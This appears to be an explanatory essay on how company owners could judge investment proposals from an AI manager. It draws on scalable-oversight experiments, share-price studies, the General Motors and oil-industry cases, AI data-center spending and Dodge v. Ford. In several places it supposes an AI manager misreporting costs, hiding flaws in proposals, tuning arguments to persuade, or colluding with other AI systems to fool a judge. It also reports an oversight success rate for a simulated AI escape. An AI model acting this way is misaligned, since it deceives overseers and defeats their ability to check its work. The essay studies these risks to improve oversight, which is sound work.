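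A test for false reporting would have the system state a project's cost and an owner then decide whether to fund it. The owner would pay the true cost, so the system could not profit by overstating it. If the system said that a project worth 200 and costing 250 would cost only 190, an owner who believed it would lose 50, and the system's only gain would be that the project went ahead. If the system funded bad projects when it decided alone but reported their costs accurately when an owner asked, owners could safely rely on its figures as long as they kept the decision for themselves.

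Such a test would be cheap enough to run thousands of times, but the system might recognize the test and behave better than it would with real money. Honesty about a cost it had just read would also be no better a reason to trust its 30-year forecasts than a good record on one-year projects.

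## Experiments on judging an adviser more capable than the judge

An AI manager might argue for a bad plant by mistake or out of dishonesty, and could be equally persuasive in both cases, so the board has to judge the argument itself. In theory, if the board reasons correctly, there is a limit to how often even the most skilled manager can mislead it. Experiments measure how often real judges judge correctly.

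Most of these experiments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. Typically, a strong AI system argues for an answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, decides whether to accept it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count the judge's mistakes.

In an arrangement called consultancy, a single system argues its case and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. A board that hears only from its manager is in a similar position.

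### Why debate might favor the truth

In debate, two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They hoped a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one, because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose one system claims that a plant will earn $11m a year and another claims $9m. The directors can't check either forecast as a whole. But as the systems attack each other's reasoning, they may turn out to disagree only about whether a large customer has signed a contract, and the directors can read the contract. The system with the false forecast has to defend every step of its argument, because its opponent needs to find only one step that fails.

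Debate works only if the judge recognizes a flaw when someone points it out. A dishonest debater may also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Two AI models that had the full story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. In the consultancy version, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

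| Help the judge received | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For a company, the difference between 78% and 88% accuracy could be large. In the earlier example of 100 plants, 30 are good and 70 are bad, and each gains or loses the owners $10m. If the board is equally accurate about both kinds, then at 88% accuracy it builds about 26 good plants and 8 bad ones, and the owners gain $180m. At 78%, they gain $80m, and at 60% they lose $100m. The board has to be right more than 70% of the time to be of any use, because it would be right 70% of the time if it refused every plant.

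Khan and colleagues also made the AI models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several versions of each argument and use the one that another model rated most convincing. In debate, AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy they became less accurate, because persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. This suggests that a board that listens only to its manager may judge investments less accurately when the manager is very persuasive.

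The judges in this experiment lacked information that the debaters had. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and all their judges were AI models. Debate led to more correct answers than consultancy on every kind of task. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

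Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it believed, as an honest manager would. The adviser was right between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the task. In consultancy, the judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong, so they added almost nothing to its own judgement. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

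### Wider gaps and stronger models

As AI managers improve, the gap in ability between manager and judge may widen. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures such gaps with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A player rated 400 points above another can expect to win about ten games in eleven.

One study estimated how well weaker AI systems could oversee one rated 400 points higher, allowing for intermediate systems that each check a slightly stronger one. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar, and 10.0% when the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger system had hidden in computer code. It succeeded 9.4% of the time in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its developer's control. The debate result is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge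 who tossed a coin after a single debate would be right half the time.

The coding game most resembles the case of a manager who hides a problem in a proposal. Stronger systems won it more often, and greater ability helped the system hiding the flaw more than the one looking for it. The hiding system benefited more because stronger systems more often produced a flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to find.

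*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a setup in which one AI model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether the solution is right, and a weaker model judges the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is like approving a bad project, which is the mistake that owners of an overinvesting firm most want to avoid. A single critique with no replies worked about as well as a longer exchange, so a full debate may not be necessary.

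In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. A board that commissioned an independent critique could make the same mistake. Because they tested only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

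Very weak judges may do better when the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

Human judges can still learn from a debate between recent models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts. About half of the 507 participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, about half of the answers were correct.

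An accuracy of 57.6% would still be too low for the board with 30 good plants in 100. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges combined their answers in a weighted vote. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The style of an argument can also sway human judges, even when an opponent has a chance to answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to an early impression. Among 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study was too small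 to show which of the four styles worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so their result may exaggerate the effect of style in an ordinary debate. But an AI manager could select proposals in the same way, by testing many versions on other AI models and sending the board the one that convinced them.

### AI systems that out-persuade experts

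*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, the largest comparison so far of AI systems with expert human persuaders. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

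The human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after coaching that showed them what the AI system would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

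| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI system's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said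 was false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

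This shows that an AI system can change what people do with their own money, at least when the sum is small, but not that the donors made a mistake, because giving to a charity has no right answer. A director deciding on a $100m plant has more at stake, and can take weeks and ask other people to check the figures. The donors had a ten-minute conversation with the AI and no opponent to point out what it had left out.

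A board is in a similar position in some ways, though. Directors get much of their information in long documents from management, and an AI manager could fill these with more claims than anyone could check. Knowing more about the issue gave people only limited protection. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

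The experiments suggest that a board might limit the length of a proposal, but this would remove only the AI system's advantage over human persuaders, since at human speed the system still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters did. The board could also wait before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a manager still in the job could repeat the argument.

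### Experts who rejected an AI system's work

Expert judges can still reject an AI system's work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of computing and web access, and had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

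Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions their evidence did not support. A check on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

The reviewers had spent months on the same question, an advantage that a board would rarely have over its manager. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents usually dropped claims that failed a test. The reviewers recognized weak research, but nobody tested whether they could still do so if an agent skillfully tried to make it look strong.

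Experts on each question took days to grade a paper this way, which is one reason the study covers only two questions. A board with hundreds of proposals would face the same problem with these reviews as it does with audits. Ordinary expert review is quicker but less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The results suggest that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

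In both runs, the agents also left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. An empire builder would have spent the money, but the agents also misjudged how much time they had, so they may not have understood their resources.

### An AI judge for the owners

Owners could try to close the gap by using their own AI system to judge the manager's proposals. It could read all two thousand proposals when the directors had time for only twenty, and it would not tire of long ones.

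*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards already use AI systems to prepare for meetings, mostly to summarize papers and tidy up minutes. Some uses are closer to judging investments. A director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal, and one chief executive has a system play an activist investor. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors reportedly use it for analysis before important meetings and to reduce human bias.

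A few boards have gone further, including that of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law. None of this shows whether AI systems improve a board's decisions. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, worries that directors will rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand.

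An AI judge would be much less useful if it made the same mistakes as the manager. Suppose each system judges 90% of plants correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 81% of plants and both wrong about 1%, so one would expect them to match on 82%. Researchers measure how similar two systems' mistakes are by comparing this with how often the systems really match:

k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

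The value k measures how much the two systems' mistakes overlap, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the systems are always wrong about the same plants. The manager misjudges ten of 100 plants. The owners' system catches nine of these mistakes if k is 0, but only four or five if k is 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, owners who buy a more capable judge may get one that shares more of the manager's mistakes. The models studied were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

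The judge may also favor a manager that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade other models' answers to exam questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

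Owners who used the same model as the manager, or one from the same developer, would therefore run the greatest risk. Using several different AI judges might be safer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of AI judges discussed a debate. Judges that were all the same model gave up correct minority opinions more readily than wrong ones, while panels of different models gave up wrong ones more readily. But none of the ways of combining AI judges made the group significantly more accurate.

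The owners should also choose the judge themselves. The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One reviewer was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An AI manager that could choose among reviewers might likewise rely too much on a lenient one when it proposes a plant.

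Engels and colleagues add that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. If they did, a critic would offer only weak objections, and the board would be more confident in a bad plant than if it had heard only from the manager.

### What a second system cannot see

The owners' system can help the board analyze a proposal, but this does not give the system access to the firm's records. If the engineers estimate in their report that the plant will earn $9m a year but the manager writes $11m in the summary, even the best analyst working from the summary will conclude that the plant is worth building. The system needs access to the engineers' report to find the mistake.

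In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, even weak judge models did better when they could read the article a question was about than with any adviser. Khan and colleagues' debates worked well partly because both debaters could read the whole story and prove that their quotations came from it. The equivalent for a company would be a critic with the same access as the manager, including the right to question engineers and customers.

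Access to the records would not be enough if the manager also wrote them. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a report but not that the report is true. An AI manager that kept the accounts, commissioned the studies and summarized the engineers' findings could give both debaters the same false information, and neither would have a reason to question it. The owners would need some records from people or systems that the manager did not control.

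A critic with full access might also find alternatives that the manager had left out, such as a smaller plant, and would have good reason to mention them if its job was to argue against the larger one. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers choose the two answers in advance and one of them is always right. In a real decision, building the plant and not building it could both be worse than building a smaller one.

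### Questions with known answers

Most of these experiments depend on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Parts of an investment proposal raise similar questions, such as whether a customer has signed a contract, what a machine costs and whether the calculations are correct. A good critic could expose these facts and a judge could check them.

No passage in the firm's records shows what the plant will earn in ten years, so two honest and able systems could disagree without either making a mistake that the judge could see. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems because a computer can check the solutions, and they say more research is needed to find out whether their results apply elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues studied a more open question and had to rely on expert opinion because there was no correct answer to compare with.

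The experiments also make the judge's job easier because each side is right equally often. A board, however, may face mostly bad proposals, and an empire-building manager would choose the ones easiest to defend.

A company could design a closer test using projects it finished years ago. Two AI systems would argue for and against an old proposal using only the records from that time, and the company would compare the judge's verdict with what the project earned. The results of a single plant may never have become public, so the AI systems would be unlikely to have learned them in training. But they would probably know what later happened to prices and demand, which nobody knew at the time. The company would also have no results for the projects it turned down.

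## What share prices, company accounts and surveys reveal about investment quality

Nobody knows for certain whether a real company should have built a particular plant, so researchers use indirect evidence, such as how the share price moved when the company announced its spending, or what the money had earned ten years later. The managers studied are all human, so this evidence shows how well outsiders judge people who know more than they do about a company's projects.

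### Share prices when companies announce their spending

An event study measures how a company's share price moves when investors learn news about it. If a firm announces a $100m plant that investors think is worth $110m, its shares should gain $10m in value at once, years before the plant earns anything. They should lose $10m if investors think it is worth only $90m. According to Stulz, Jensen helped invent the method in a 1969 paper with Eugene Fama and two others.

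McConnell and Muscarella used it to test whether managers overinvest in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985). They collected 658 announcements of company-wide spending plans from 1975 to 1981 and assumed that investors had expected each budget to stay the same. They compared each share's return over two days with its usual two-day return, which was between 0.1% and 0.3% for most groups. The industrial totals in the table also include the exploration budgets shown in the last two rows.

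| Announcement | Number | Average two-day return | Share of prices that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial firms, larger budget | 427 | +1.21% | 62% |
| Industrial firms, smaller budget | 120 | −1.52% | 21% |
| Utilities, larger budget | 83 | −0.09% | 41% |
| Utilities, smaller budget | 28 | −0.13% | 32% |
| Mainly oil and gas exploration, larger budget | 84 | −0.55% | 35% |
| Mainly oil and gas exploration, smaller budget | 9 | +1.49% | 67% |

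McConnell and Muscarella found that industrial companies' share prices rose when the companies announced larger investment budgets and fell when they announced cuts. The result held when McConnell and Muscarella left out announcements that came with other news about the company. If managers usually invested too much, share prices should have moved the other way. Utilities' share prices hardly moved. McConnell and Muscarella had expected this because regulators set the prices utilities charge so that new investment earns roughly the cost of capital, which gives it an NPV of about zero.

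But investors may have been reacting to more than the projects. When industrial firms raised their yearly budgets, the increase averaged about 0.7% of the value of their shares, while the shares gained about 1% more than usual. That is a gain of roughly $1.50 for each extra dollar of spending. If the projects alone explained it, the new plants would have had to be worth about $2.50 per dollar spent, and few investments are that good. Larger increases did not bring larger gains either, although McConnell and Muscarella point out that the value of a dollar of investment differs between firms.

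A more likely explanation is that investors also took a larger budget as a sign that the existing business was doing well. McConnell and Muscarella could not rule this out, but they thought that if it were true, utilities' share prices would have risen too. The comparison is not decisive, because regulation limits how much a utility's owners can gain from good news.

Companies are also more likely to announce spending they expect investors to like, and investors may misjudge that spending at first. Researchers have found that firms that invest heavily tend to have lower share returns afterwards. This could mean that investors were too optimistic about the spending, or that the new projects made the firm less risky and so lowered the return investors required.

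Even if investors are right on average, one company's share price is a poor guide to one project. Prices rose after 62% of industrial budgets and 35% of exploration budgets. If those were the rates for good and bad plans respectively, and a board thought a plan was equally likely to be either, a price rise should increase its confidence in the plan only from 50% to about 64%.

### The oil companies

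The fall in share prices after exploration announcements fits Jensen's account of the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded. Then people used less oil, and interest rates and the cost of finding oil went up. The industry needed to shrink, but its existing wells still brought in a great deal of cash. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5bn, 28% of the total for the 200 leading firms in one business magazine's survey.

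Jensen argued that managers spent this money on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital. He cited B. Picchi's analysis of 30 large oil firms, which found that their exploration and development spending earned less than 10% before tax between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of the value of the oil and gas they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Exxon, for example, bought a maker of electrical equipment and an office equipment company.

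The share price evidence alone would not prove this. Exploration was the one clear exception among seven kinds of spending, and McConnell and Muscarella warned against reading too much into a pattern found by dividing up the data. The nine cuts in exploration budgets were too few to show that investors welcomed them. In 55 other cases, a company announced a larger budget that combined exploration with general plant and equipment, and its shares rose 2.27% on average. Colleagues suggested that the shares of companies with larger exploration budgets might instead have fallen because investors took the increase as a sign that oil had become more expensive to develop, or that the company had less of it than they thought.

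Picchi's figures make Jensen's reading more convincing because they are based on what the spending earned. If Jensen was right, investors recognized that the spending was a bad investment while it was still going on, even though the managers knew far more about their oil fields. But the companies did not need these investors' money, so a lower share price did not stop them from drilling. According to Jensen, it took takeovers and the threat of them to cut the spending, and three large oil mergers alone made shareholders more than $17bn richer.

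### Measuring overinvestment from company accounts

Owners who don't trust the share price could compare a company's investment with what similar companies invest. In 2006 the accounting researcher Scott Richardson turned this idea into a measure of overinvestment that could cover thousands of firms.

Richardson first subtracted the spending needed to maintain existing assets from each firm's total investment. The average firm in his sample invested 13.1% of its assets each year, and maintenance accounted for 5.7 percentage points of that. He then predicted each firm's new investment from things an outsider can observe, such as its growth prospects, size, age, debt, cash and investment in the previous year. If the firm invested more than predicted, he counted the difference as overinvestment. The firms with the most free cash flow overinvested most, as Jensen's theory implies, and those with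 activist shareholders seemed to overinvest less.

The prediction leaves out whatever only the manager knows. If the model predicts that a firm will invest $70m, and the manager finds and funds another good project that costs $30m, the measure will count the project as $30m of overinvestment. If a different firm wastes $30m every year, its past investment will raise the prediction, and some or all of the waste will disappear from the measure. Waste common to every firm disappears too, because the method makes the average overinvestment zero.

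What Richardson measures is therefore

investment above prediction = waste + good projects that outsiders could not predict

Measured overinvestment includes both waste and good projects that outsiders could not predict, and the second part grows with the manager's informational advantage. Suppose the two parts are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of $10m across firms. Waste then accounts for half of the variance in measured overinvestment. If the standard deviation of the second part is $30m instead, waste accounts for only a tenth. If AI managers knew much more than human ones, the measure would mostly reflect their better information, and owners who used it to limit spending would cancel good projects.

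Ovtchinnikov and McConnell (2009), in *Capital Market Imperfections and the Sensitivity of Investment to Stock Prices*, faced the same problem when they wanted to know how far firms fell short of the ideal amount of investment, which nobody can observe. Richardson answered that his measure could contain error as long as it rose and fell with true overinvestment. The pattern he found suggests that cash affects spending but doesn't show why. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, accepted that investment follows current cash flow too closely but saw conceptual and practical problems in Richardson's attempt to identify the cause. Managers who are too optimistic or find it expensive to raise money would also invest more when they had more cash.

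### General Motors in the 1980s

Another way to judge a company's investments is to look at what the company is worth years later. In his 1993 presidential address to the American Finance Association, Jensen did this for 432 large firms from 1980 to 1990. He estimated how much richer the owners would have been if each firm had put its research spending, and its capital spending beyond depreciation, into financial investments that earned 10% a year.

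General Motors came last. It spent $67.2bn in this way, and its shares were worth $26.2bn at the end of 1990. Invested at 10% a year, the $67.2bn would have grown to about $109bn. After allowing for debt and payouts, Jensen estimated that the spending had cost the owners about $100bn, or between $90bn and $115bn depending on what the company would have been worth without it. Stulz summarizes this as $100bn spent beyond the change in the company's value, but much of the $100bn is the return that the owners missed. Jensen noted that the spending could have bought both Toyota and Honda, which together were worth $21.5bn in 1985.

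Heavy spending was not a reliable sign of waste. General Electric spent $19.9bn and, by the same method, ended up about $30bn ahead. The average firm also did better than the 10% alternative, though partly because the stock market was strong and the sample excluded firms that had failed.

The estimate also can't separate bad projects from bad management. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) discusses how General Motors treated its suppliers and factory workers as interchangeable and kept expertise in separate departments. If this was the main problem, a factory that would have been a good investment for Toyota could have been a bad one for General Motors. Anyone judging the investment would have had to understand the whole organization to see this in advance.

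Most importantly, the judgment came too late. General Motors had spent about $30bn of the $67bn by the end of 1985, so a judge who recognized the problem then could have saved more than half. The board did not remove the chief executive until 1992. Comparing results with forecasts can help owners decide whether to trust a manager next time, but a large program may be over before the results are clear.

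### What managers learn from investors, and how well they forecast

Outsiders can know more than managers about some things. The manager of the $100m plant has seen the engineers' reports, but investors who trade the company's shares may know more about its customers, its competitors or the economy. Each investor may know only a little, but their trades combine this knowledge in the share price.

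In 2007, Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang tested whether managers use the private information in share prices. They estimated how much of it each firm's share price contained, partly from how much the price moved independently of the market. Where prices contained more of it, investment followed the share price more closely, even after they allowed for what managers seemed to know already. They concluded that managers learn from the price. An AI manager could do the same, so the information in the price would not give the owners an advantage over it. But a manager who ignored a falling share price would have to explain why investors were wrong.

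Investment and share prices can also move together when managers learn nothing from investors. In Ovtchinnikov and McConnell's model, better opportunities raise both a firm's investment and its share price. Their evidence from more than 10,000 American firms fits this, since investment followed the growth of sales and assets as well as the share price.

Share prices can mislead managers too. *Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (Polk and Sapienza, 2009) finds that firms invest more when their shares appear to be overpriced, and looks for a reason other than the cheap money they could raise by selling shares. Stulz recalls that Jensen assumed for most of his career that share prices were right, but argued in 2005 that overpriced shares tempt managers to keep the price up in ways that destroy value in the long run. Owners who rated an AI manager on the share price would give it the same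 incentive.

Surveys show executives know less about the future than they think. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market from finance chiefs over ten years. The executives gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but only 36% of the ranges did. Those who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms' prospects, and their firms invested more.

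If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide. Suppose a finance chief with this habit forecasts that the plant will earn $11m a year and is 80% sure that it will earn between $10m and $12m. That implies a 10% chance that the plant will earn less than the $10m it needs, but the real chance is about one in three. The board could correct for this if it had enough of the finance chief's earlier forecasts.

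### The AI data centers

The American companies Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta are building data centers for artificial intelligence, a bet far larger than any in Jensen's examples. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at about $750bn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they spent $207bn in the third quarter, up from $113bn a year earlier. The plans shown in the table for Microsoft and Meta come from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

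| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Accounting free cash flow, third quarter | Share price after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | −7% |
| Alphabet | up to $205bn | over $50bn | −$9.1bn | −13% |
| Microsoft | $175bn | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | little change |
| Meta | about $150bn | $35bn | −$2.1bn | −10% |

Three of the four had no cash left from the quarter's operations, so they would have had to pay for any dividends or share repurchases with savings or outside money. A year earlier the same three had a combined free cash flow of $36.4bn.

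These accounting figures don't show whether the companies owe their shareholders cash. The four companies' operations brought in roughly $180bn in the quarter. None of that was free cash flow in Jensen's sense if every data center is worth building, but shareholders could have received much of it if most of the data centers aren't.

#### What the share prices showed

In April 2026 Alphabet and Meta each added $10bn to their spending plans on the same day. Alphabet's shares rose 6.6% in late trading and Meta's fell more than 6%, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Investors could see what Alphabet was getting for its money, because it rents computing power to other companies and customers had signed contracts for more than $460bn of future work. Meta has no such business, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told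 analysts that it did not have "a very precise plan" for each AI product.

This may not show that the market can distinguish between two investments of the same size, because each company published its quarterly results at the same time, and Alphabet's were excellent. An analyst quoted in City AM's *Big Tech results* called Meta's increase modest relative to its existing plans, and his firm thought investors had overreacted. Six months earlier, Meta's shares had fallen more than 8% when it announced both higher spending for the next year and a tax charge of nearly $16bn, as CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025) reported. McConnell and Muscarella could leave out announcements that came with other news and still have hundreds to study, but that isn't possible with four companies that announce their plans alongside their results.

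In October 2026 Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500bn in value in a day. Its cloud business had more than doubled in a year and its spending plan had not changed, but growth in its search advertising had slowed. Even if all of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 proved worthless, that would explain only about $205bn of the loss, so investors must also have become more pessimistic about its existing business or about spending in later years.

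Zuckerberg's vague answer may have lowered Meta's market value. An AI manager could have written a precise plan for every product in minutes, and the shares might then have fallen less, whether or not the plans were good. This inference from the persuasion experiments suggests that investors who judge spending partly by how well the manager explains it would be easier to mislead.

#### The case for and against the spending

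The best argument for the spending is that customers are already paying. In the third quarter, sales grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's. Microsoft's finance chief said in April that its AI investments were earning better margins than its cloud business had at the same stage, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). Meta's finance chief said the company had underestimated how much computing power it would need.

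Supporters can also argue that the potential gain is large enough to justify an investment that will probably fail. But outsiders can't check the size of that gain, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate the odds of success.

Critics worry that Alphabet's new AI products are taking business from its old ones. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. If people would have used Google anyway, some of the spending only protects revenue the company already had. That can still be a good investment if the revenue would otherwise have gone to a competitor, but an outsider can't observe what would have happened without the spending.

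The answer also depends on how long the equipment lasts. At a cost of capital of 10%, $750bn of data centers would have to earn $75bn a year after running costs if they lasted for ever, about $122bn if they lasted ten years, and about $198bn if they lasted five. Microsoft's AI products were bringing in revenue at a rate of $37bn a year in April, before costs. That revenue comes from earlier investment and is growing fast, so it doesn't show that the new spending will fail. The companies' engineers probably know more than investors about how soon they will need to replace the chips, but they also have to guess what customers will pay for computing power in 2031.

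An AI manager that knew everything about its own company would face much the same uncertainty. Owners could check the signed contracts and the cost of the buildings, then treat the rest as a bet and limit its size. They could also ask the manager to build in stages and say in advance what results would make it stop, though building in stages could let a competitor get there first.

#### What shareholders can do when founders control the votes

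Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet in the same way. The other shareholders at these two companies can't replace the board against the founders' wishes, and rivals can't take the companies over as they did the oil firms. Shareholders could sue, but courts rarely second-guess investments. No founder has a majority of the votes at Amazon or Microsoft, so shareholders there could at least vote the directors out.

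Investors' main remaining power is to refuse new money. For years these companies could pay for everything themselves, the situation that worried Jensen, but they are now raising money from investors again. The four and the software company Oracle sold $218bn of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Alphabet has planned to sell $85bn of securities and Meta $95bn. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large data-center companies could reach $1,163bn in 2027, about $163bn more than their operations would bring in.

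A lower share price matters more to a company that has to sell shares. After a 13% fall, Alphabet would have to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount, and the founders would bear part of that cost because they are shareholders too.

Lenders are a weaker check because, as in Hart and Moore's model, they care whether the company as a whole can repay them. Someone who lends to Alphabet can expect repayment from search advertising even if the data centers earn very little, so the loan is little evidence that the data centers are worth building. Investors would judge the projects more directly if each data center had to raise its own money and repay it from its own earnings, but founders who control the votes would have to agree to this.

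## How courts and tax authorities have judged retained profits

Shareholders who think their company is keeping too much money can ask a court to order a dividend. Courts usually refuse, but in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay out more than $19m. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to decide whether companies need the profits they keep, because the law penalizes those that hoard money to help their shareholders avoid tax. Judges and tax officials know much less about a business than its managers do, and they have mostly looked for ways to decide without valuing its projects.

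### Dodge v. Ford

In the year to July 1916, Ford Motor Company made a profit of about $60m and finished with $52.6m in cash. Henry Ford owned 58% of the shares. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who had started their own car company, owned 10%. Since 1911 the company had paid $41m in special dividends on top of a regular $1.2m a year. In the summer of 1916 Henry Ford decided to pay only the regular dividend for the time being and reinvest the remaining profits in the business.

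Ostrander's opinion for the court in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) put the cost of the company's plans at about $24.2m. Ford wanted to spend $11.3m on a plant by the River Rouge, near Detroit, to smelt its own iron, and most of the rest on roughly doubling its main factory. It also cut the price of its car from $440 to $360. It could have sold at least 600,000 cars at the old price, so it gave up at least $48m a year by cutting the price.

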